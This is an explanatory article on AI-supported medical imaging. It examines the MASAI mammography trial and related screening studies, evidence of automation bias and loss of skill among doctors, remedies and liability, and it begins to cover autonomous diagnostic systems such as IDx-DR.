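AI-supported reading saves a lot of work, so a screening service might adopt it even if it were no better than two radiologists. MASAI was therefore a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. They calculated the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it, along with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such trials.

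| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 1.00 | AI reduces interval cancers |
| Includes 1.00, but ends below 1.20 | AI is not worse by more than 20%, and could be better, equal or slightly worse |
| Extends above 1.20 | The trial can't rule out an unacceptable increase |

"Non-inferior" means no worse than the comparison by more than a set margin, which is not the same as equally good. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a 20% margin would allow up to 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

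### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and the researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis. In the AI group, Transpara, the CNN-based product, scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Live Science, *'A second set of eyes'*).

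This arrangement accounts for the reduction in readings. If a tenth of examinations score 10, 100 examinations need 90 + 20 = 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The reduction in the trial was 44%.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
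| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

The gain in detection became clearer as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant. In both groups, 1.5% of examinations were false positives.

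### Did AI cut interval cancers by 12%?

The ratio of 0.88 was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about two trials out of five. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the fall as nonsignificant. *MASAI RCT* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, announced a 12% reduction, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrongly called the decreases significant.

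The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, but the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to 32 more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI, to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

Even the non-inferiority result was close. By a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. The actual result would have failed with a 15% margin. The best estimate still favours AI, and a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, which is valuable to a service short of radiologists when AI also cuts reading by 44%. But the data don't establish that AI reduced the number of missed cancers.

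The same caution applies to the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons descriptively and did not test them statistically. The largest relative difference was 27%, for the aggressive subtypes. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio between the groups, which includes the possibility of no difference. The pattern is still encouraging enough to look for in other trials.

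### Why did sensitivity rise so much more?

Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening in the AI group and 264 in the control group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93 instead of 82), its sensitivity would still have been 78.5%. About 70% of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

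Randomisation should give both groups similar numbers of tumours at the start, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 421 cancers in the AI group and 357 in the group screened without AI. Radiologists using AI found 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval between screenings. Any part of the remaining difference of 64 that is not due to chance must come from cancers that, without AI, would have been diagnosed after follow-up ended or never.

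Many of the additional cancers seem to have been worth finding. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as evidence of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for in situ cancers such as DCIS was similar with AI (90.7%) and without it (91.8%).

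If AI brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group at the next screening round. Finding as many would strengthen the case for overdiagnosis. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round and is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms.

### Three studies that compared detection

PRAIM in Germany, ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm and AI-STREAM in South Korea tested AI in working screening programmes, but none randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. PRAIM's detection rates in the table are statistically adjusted.

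| Study | Source of the comparison | Women | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 461,818 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI and two radiologists read every mammogram | 55,581 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist gave an opinion before and after seeing the AI's | 24,543 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

#### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software, Vara MG, combines several deep CNNs. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer.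 Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through Vara's viewer. The "normal" tags were visible in the worklist before anyone opened an examination. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. They did this partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. This moved suspicious examinations, and with them cancers, into the comparison group.

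The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, the detection rate was about 8% higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and afterwards it was 17.6% higher. The recall rate was higher with AI before the correction (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3).

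Several checks support the method, including a test with a pretend intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. But unlike MASAI's results, the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment.

More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, whose detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Radiologists also found fewer high-grade invasive cancers with AI, 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8. This is one of many subgroup results and may mean nothing, but high-grade tumours are the most important ones for a programme to catch. Follow-up of two to three years should show whether any were missed and later appeared as interval cancers. Until then, PRAIM can't show whether German radiologists missed more or fewer cancers with AI.

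#### ScreenTrustCAD

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of unequal groups by having every woman's mammogram read in the same way. At one Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and Lunit's AI software, Insight MMG, each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, the case went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

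Two radiologists found 250 cancers, and one radiologist plus AI found 261. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, but 8 cancers would have been missed without the second radiologist. Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore changed which women had their cancers found, as well as how many. Abnormal readings rose by 21%, but radiologists dismissed so many of them in the consensus discussion that recalls fell by 4%.

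The non-inferiority margin was a 15% drop in detection, or about 37 of the 250 cancers. The researchers chose it because the least sensitive quarter of Swedish radiologists had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The margin is generous, but that hardly matters because the 95% interval for the ratio of cancers found ran from 1.00 to 1.09. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs and had no part in the design or analysis.

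The design that makes this comparison clean also rules out a comparison of interval cancers. When only the AI flagged a tumour, the woman was recalled and treated, so nobody can know whether it would have become apparent before her next screening. The planned 23-month follow-up can show which cancers were missed by all three readers or dismissed in the discussion, but not what would have happened to the same women under ordinary double reading.

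#### AI-STREAM

In many countries, only one reader examines each mammogram. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied that arrangement at six South Korean university hospitals, also with Lunit's software. A breast radiologist read each mammogram and recorded an opinion, which the system then locked. The radiologist then saw the AI's score and markings and recorded a final opinion. The number of cancers found rose from 123 to 140, while the recall rate barely changed, from 4.48% to 4.53%. Eleven of the 17 extra cancers were invasive.

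Radiologists who know that a second opinion is coming may take less care with their first reading, and they might have found some tumours simply by looking twice. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which information changed a radiologist's mind. The readers were also specialists with more than ten years' experience, whereas general radiologists do most of the screening in South Korea. In a separate simulation, general radiologists found 95 cancers alone and 120 with AI, but their recall rate rose from 6.3% to 6.9%.

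Results on interval cancers are due after 2026, when the researchers link their data to the national cancer registry. These results will show how many cancers radiologists missed when using AI. However, the study has no comparison group screened without AI, because AI informed every woman's final result.

### Fewer interval cancers with AI and MRI

A trial published on 30 November 2026, ScreenTrustMRI, showed a large fall in interval cancers, though it used AI for a different purpose. Software scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared, to identify the women most likely to have a missed cancer or to develop one soon. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the 2024 paper on the trial's design, the researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9% and randomly assigned those who agreed to an MRI scan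 or to no further imaging.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results for 1,315 women after 27 months. The researchers counted an "early detection failure" when a woman had an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, cancer in the lymph nodes or an interval cancer. There were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, those rates represent roughly three women with MRI and 17 without it. These numbers are small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

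MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women, or one for about every 52 women scanned. The group without MRI must therefore have had at least 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about eleven times the rate among women screened without AI in MASAI. The software, which Hall describes only as image-based, clearly picked out women at high risk.

The trial can't show that AI selected women for MRI better than another method would have, because every participant had a high AI score. The researchers compare their result with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and reduced interval cancers by only 4.1 per 1,000. The comparison favours AI, but the two trials had different patients. Their trial also didn't test whether AI can replace a radiologist, because MRI found the tumours.

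*Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy as the other field where randomised trials give strong evidence that AI helps doctors find abnormalities. Many of the growths removed during colonoscopy would never have become malignant, so finding more of them may not mean fewer later cancers. For lung cancer on chest X-rays, the equivalent of an interval cancer would be a tumour diagnosed in the year or two after a clear X-ray. A trial that counted only the suspicious spots found with AI could not show that fewer lung cancers were missed.

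### How far do the Swedish results apply?

MASAI tested one product in one country. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the images came from one type of mammography machine, the readers had moderate to high experience, and the researchers recorded no data on race or ethnicity. The single machine type is a serious limitation because in Scotland a software upgrade alone multiplied the number of women flagged.

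American radiologists interviewed by Hall said that the United States has no second reader to replace, so it would not get the saving in work that makes non-inferiority attractive in Sweden. AI-STREAM is more relevant to the United States, but its evidence is weaker. One of the radiologists, Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh, was less worried about the product, Transpara, because other researchers have tested it widely on different populations and machines, but she pointed out that the Swedish trial covered only one round of screening.

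The product has also changed since MASAI, which used Transpara 1.7. But the update that Larsen and colleagues tested was no better at flagging interval cancers, so there is little reason to assume that repeating MASAI with that version would show a clearer fall in them.

No trial has yet measured whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths from breast cancer. Lång argues in Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality, so lowering it would probably help patients. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a fall in interval cancers, which MASAI doesn't demonstrate. Lång's team is running Transpara on the mammograms of the women screened without AI to see whether it helps radiologists more with high-risk or low-risk images, and is calculating the costs.

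Some of the investigators consider the evidence good enough to act on. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher on ScreenTrustCAD, said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* in 2023 that AI could now assist radiologists and replace some of their readings. Trial data on interval cancers did not become available until more than two years later. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. The MASAI results are reasonable grounds for using it to save work, provided the regions keep counting interval cancers.

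Britain is preparing its own trial, EDITH. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists. About 2.9 in 1,000 British women have an interval cancer in the three years between screenings, so a British trial could confirm a 12% fall in that rate with about 700,000 women instead of 1.2 million. But it would take longer, because the interval cancers can't be fully counted until three years after the last woman's mammogram.

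## Do doctors catch the network's mistakes?

In all four large screening studies, radiologists made the final decision about which women to recall. Having a doctor check the network's output is the usual safeguard for diagnostic AI. Relying on it means assuming that the doctor and the network make different mistakes and that the doctor can tell when to disagree.

Suppose 100 women have cancer. A radiologist working alone would find 80 of the cancers, a network would also find 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the radiologist acts on all the network's correct alarms, the total found depends on how many of the network's 20 missed cancers the radiologist finds.

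| How the radiologist reads mammograms the network has cleared | Cancers found among the network's 20 misses | Cancers found in total |
|---|---|---|
| As carefully as without the network | 16 | 96 |
| Half as effectively | 8 | 88 |
| Accepts every all-clear | 0 | 80 |

In the last row, the radiologist and the network together do no better than either would alone. A careful radiologist could also end up in the middle row if the cancers the network misses are hard for people to see too. A radiologist who reaches 96 by accepting every alarm also accepts all the false ones.

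Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, and over the past few years have measured it in doctors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Radiologists given false advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

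| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than not when the advice was wrong.

Bad advice probably accounts for only part of the gap between 80% and 20% in the table. The left-hand column shows performance with correct advice, and Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not measure how the radiologists did without any. Readers often disagree about the exact category. In a 2026 study of trainees, described below, unaided readers matched the experts' category in only 46.6% of readings. Correct advice therefore probably raised the figures in the left-hand column, which widened the gap.

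Unlike in real use, no patient's care depended on the answers, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Radiologists might soon stop trusting software that made so many errors, but they might also check it less if errors were rare. The problem may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

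### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested Lunit's commercial mammography software, though their abstract does not name the type of network. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It had missed 14 cancers and marked suspicious areas in 14 women without cancer.

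On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found without AI. The readers may have looked at some of the tumours and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

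Although the software raised false alarms on those 14 cases, the readers' specificity on them rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the software displayed three marks. The highest suspicion score among the three was 35%, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

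Another explanation is that the readers were less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar pattern in 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
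|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study with AI | 75% | 86% |

With so many cancers in the test, the radiologists flagged far more women than radiologists had in ordinary screening. The researchers had tuned the AI to match that ordinary screening, and with its help the radiologists flagged fewer women, though still more than usual. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. In tests with many cancers, some apparent automation bias may therefore be radiologists returning towards their usual rate of flagging.

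Other readers have used AI marks well. RSNA reports on a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With AI, they were more accurate, took no longer, and spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours.

Even if the figures from Taib and colleagues are right, readers can still find more cancers with AI than without it. If the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, readers would find about seven of those 10 alone but only four with AI, a loss of three. The total still rises if the software's marks lead readers to at least four cancers among the other 90 that they would have overlooked alone. If the software misses 40, the loss is about 13, and readers would have to offset it with extra cancers found among only 60 others.

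The MASAI trial measured both effects in a working screening programme. Radiologists found more cancers with AI and there were slightly fewer interval cancers, so the gains seem to have outweighed any losses of this kind. Experience with older computer-aided detection software shows that this is not guaranteed. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted the software for mammograms. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

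### Does experience protect doctors?

Three smaller experiments suggest that beginners are the most easily misled. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists check brain scans from 20 people for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. In ten of the cases, the software, a commercial product called mdbrain, raised at least one false alarm. The radiologists saw its marks before examining the scan.

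Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the site of a false alarm contained no aneurysm. With AI, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But the least experienced readers' sensitivity also rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while the other six readers already had a sensitivity above 90% without it.

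Kim and colleagues included no case in which the software missed an aneurysm. Many readers said they assumed its makers had tuned it for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about misses. An experiment with such cases might therefore have found a larger effect, including among the specialists.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. The AI was a ResNet-152 CNN trained on MURA, the bone and joint collection whose labels miss many worn joints. It had done well on held-out MURA images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. Each participant assessed up to three of these examinations, first unaided and then with the network's advice.

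| | Change in accuracy when the network was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, so even a poor network helped on average. But the participants' initial accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because 43% were viewing the X-rays on a mobile phone, and almost any useful hint would have improved it. The difference between students and qualified staff in the last column is also uncertain, since it comes from fewer than 100 final decisions.

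*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ten trainee radiologists in Romania. The trainees graded mammograms alone, and four weeks later saw their answers again alongside the output of BreastView, which the paper describes only as AI-based. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings. Of these changes, 131 were towards the consensus of two experts and 80 were away from it.

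The trainees' confidence changed much more than their accuracy. The share of readings with high confidence rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be chance. In 325 readings, the trainee kept the same category but changed how confident they were in it, and in 271 of those they said this was because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The gain was clearer for breasts that the experts found suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The trainees rated 82% of these as equally suspicious, up from 72%, with no rise in false alarms. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so the second look may account for some of these changes.

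Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed a much larger experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Some improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who improved.

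Skill did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when skill and the effect of AI were measured on the same patients. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of unaided cases will probably do better on the same cases next time, even if the AI contributes nothing. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, the association disappeared.

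The AI's own error mattered most. The radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 percentage points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' estimate, but rose by 17 points when the AI was wrong by more than 80, though such large errors were rare. Predictions that were too high did more harm than those that were too low, the opposite of what Taib and colleagues found in mammography. One possible reason is that the radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, so a low number from the AI often moved them in the right direction.

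These results can be reconciled. If inexperienced doctors gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, the two effects could cancel out in an average. The participants also differed. Kim's beginners had at most a year's experience of reading brain scans, whereas half of the radiologists Yu and colleagues surveyed had been practising for more than six years. Experience still matters when doctors use AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 review that pools many studies, found that junior doctors using AI did worse than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for the type of scan.

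### Why accurate advice can fail to help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. It is the latest version of a study first released in 2023, and Yu and colleagues used part of the same data. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without probabilities from a neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

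The network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the consensus of five specialists. Showing the radiologists its predictions reduced the average difference between their assessments and the network's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the network gave a finding a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Access to the clinical history, which the network did not receive, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

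Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how radiologists combine the evidence. A simplified form of their model is

final odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio of the AI's result)ᵇ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a result is among ill patients than among healthy ones. The exponent b is the weight the radiologist gives the ratio, where 1 is full weight.

Suppose a disease affects one patient in ten, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is nine times as common in ill patients, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The network also estimates a 50% probability for this patient, so its result has a likelihood ratio of nine too. The combined odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, if the network has detected something unrelated to the shadow, but the probability should stay at 50% if it is responding to the same shadow.

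In the best-fitting model, radiologists give the network too little weight and treat its opinion as independent of their own. With b at 0.5, such a radiologist would multiply the odds by three and arrive at 75% in both situations, which is too low when the network adds new information and too high when it doesn't. Doctors can be less accurate with AI than without it because they count the same evidence twice; underweighting alone would only waste some of the benefit.

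Radiologists followed wrong advice in one experiment and gave too little weight to good advice in another. We would expect both results if doctors can't tell which advice is good and move part of the way towards all of it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until doctors stop making these mistakes, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. That conclusion depends on the setting. The radiologists saw probabilities with no marks on the image, and they had seen only 50 examples of the network's output before they began. Months of daily use might teach them when to trust it. The experiment also measured agreement with specialists rather than whether the patients had the disease.

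### Do heat maps help doctors spot errors?

A heat map of the areas that influenced the network may do little to help doctors catch its mistakes, although in principle a doctor who sees it highlighting the wrong part of the image could reject the network's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

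In the radiographers' experiment, Rainey and colleagues showed each participant a heat map before the network's diagnosis. On X-rays with an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the map, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. Some participants may have lost confidence in a correct diagnosis when the map highlighted a different part of the image.

Neither study used a network with a known bias, so neither directly tests whether a heat map would expose one. There are reasons to doubt that it would. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation can increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Pesapane advises trainees to treat a heat map as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

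### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors who come to rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on the live video. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software.

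Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study was observational, with no random assignment of patients to the two periods, so the software may not have caused the fall. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Three months of data also can't show whether a loss of skill would last. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a literature search that ran until August 2026, found no other direct evidence of lost skill in any specialty and treats the result as an early signal.

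A loss of this size would matter most when the software is unavailable. In one randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a clinic that always uses it could still find adenomas in more patients than it did before adopting it. But if doctors do get worse at working unaided, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the unaided results will be lower than they used to be.

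### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

#### Reading first

Pesapane recommends that doctors form an opinion before they open the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. Some of the most successful studies worked this way. AI-STREAM locked the radiologist's first opinion. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MASAI radiologists read each mammogram before they saw the software's marks.

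Reading first doesn't remove the problem, however. The radiographers and the Romanian trainees gave their own answers first, and wrong advice still misled some of them. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues always collected the unaided assessment before showing the AI's, and found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. Reading first also takes longer. Kim's readers, who looked at the AI's marks first, took 136 seconds per case instead of 179, and would probably lose some of that saving if they had to read every scan unaided beforehand.

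#### Showing uncertainty

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that software should show the probability of each output so that doctors know when to be sceptical. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists these probabilities, and the radiologists did worse when the probabilities were in the uncertain middle range. A number alone may be harder to use than an instruction. The three-zone display described earlier, which shows radiologists when to rely on themselves, had better results in a small study. Like deferral, displaying uncertainty doesn't help doctors catch errors the network makes with high confidence. Rainey's network, for example, was 99.3% confident that one abnormal X-ray was normal.

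#### Training doctors to expect errors

Teaching doctors about AI in general does not seem to be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the suggestions in three cases contained deliberate errors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

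None of these experiments tested a more specific exercise, in which doctors practise on cases the AI is known to get wrong and then see the right answer. The radiographers' trust in the network fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a five-point scale after three examinations, although nobody told them the correct diagnoses. But lower trust helps only if doctors become more sceptical of the network's wrong answers than of its right ones.

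#### Changing the software or the workload

Taib and colleagues suggest that makers should set thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, because the readers in their study coped better with false alarms than with missed cancers. This would produce more marks, and their readers took 34 seconds over a mammogram with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for one with none. The suggestion also assumes that readers can recognise a false alarm, which the beginners in Kim's study often could not.

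Limiting how many images a doctor reads in a day could plausibly reduce misses, since fatigue and hurried reading contribute to them. None of these studies varied the workload, so they don't show what the limit should be. AI reduced the reading workload in MASAI, which could let doctors read more slowly, but a service could instead screen more patients.

Even experienced radiologists who are used to a good product may not notice when an update makes it worse, according to an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases, a check that doesn't depend on a busy doctor noticing a problem.

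### Who gets the blame?

A doctor who disagrees with the software takes a legal risk as well as a medical one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, malpractice law judges doctors by the customary standard of care, and using AI is not yet customary. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice.

Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's experiment said that the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there. Another said that a positive AI result unsettles the doctors who order the scans, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

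It is less clear that fear of being sued changes doctors' decisions. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the most experienced readers recommended slightly fewer MRI scans with AI than without it (six instead of eight). Beginners recommended more, but the whole increase could have occurred simply because they believed the software. Nobody could sue over a test case, though, so the experiment may understate the effect of legal fear. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

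In a September 2026 opinion article cited in the same review, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the software's recommendation, and to give a reason beyond the fact that the software made it. Pesapane suggests writing one line each time a doctor disagrees with the software. Once the patients' outcomes are known, a department could use these notes to see how often its doctors overruled the software and whether the doctor or the software was right.

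## When may a network decide without a doctor?

If doctors overlook many of a network's mistakes, having them check every image adds less safety than it seems to. A clinic could instead let the network decide some cases alone. The FDA first allowed this for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which staff at a general practice can use to find out whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist.

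### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten American primary care practices. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took two pictures of each eye. The software checks the quality of the pictures and prompts staff to retake them if necessary. Separate detectors then identify signs such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another program combines their outputs into one result. All the detectors are CNNs except the one for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

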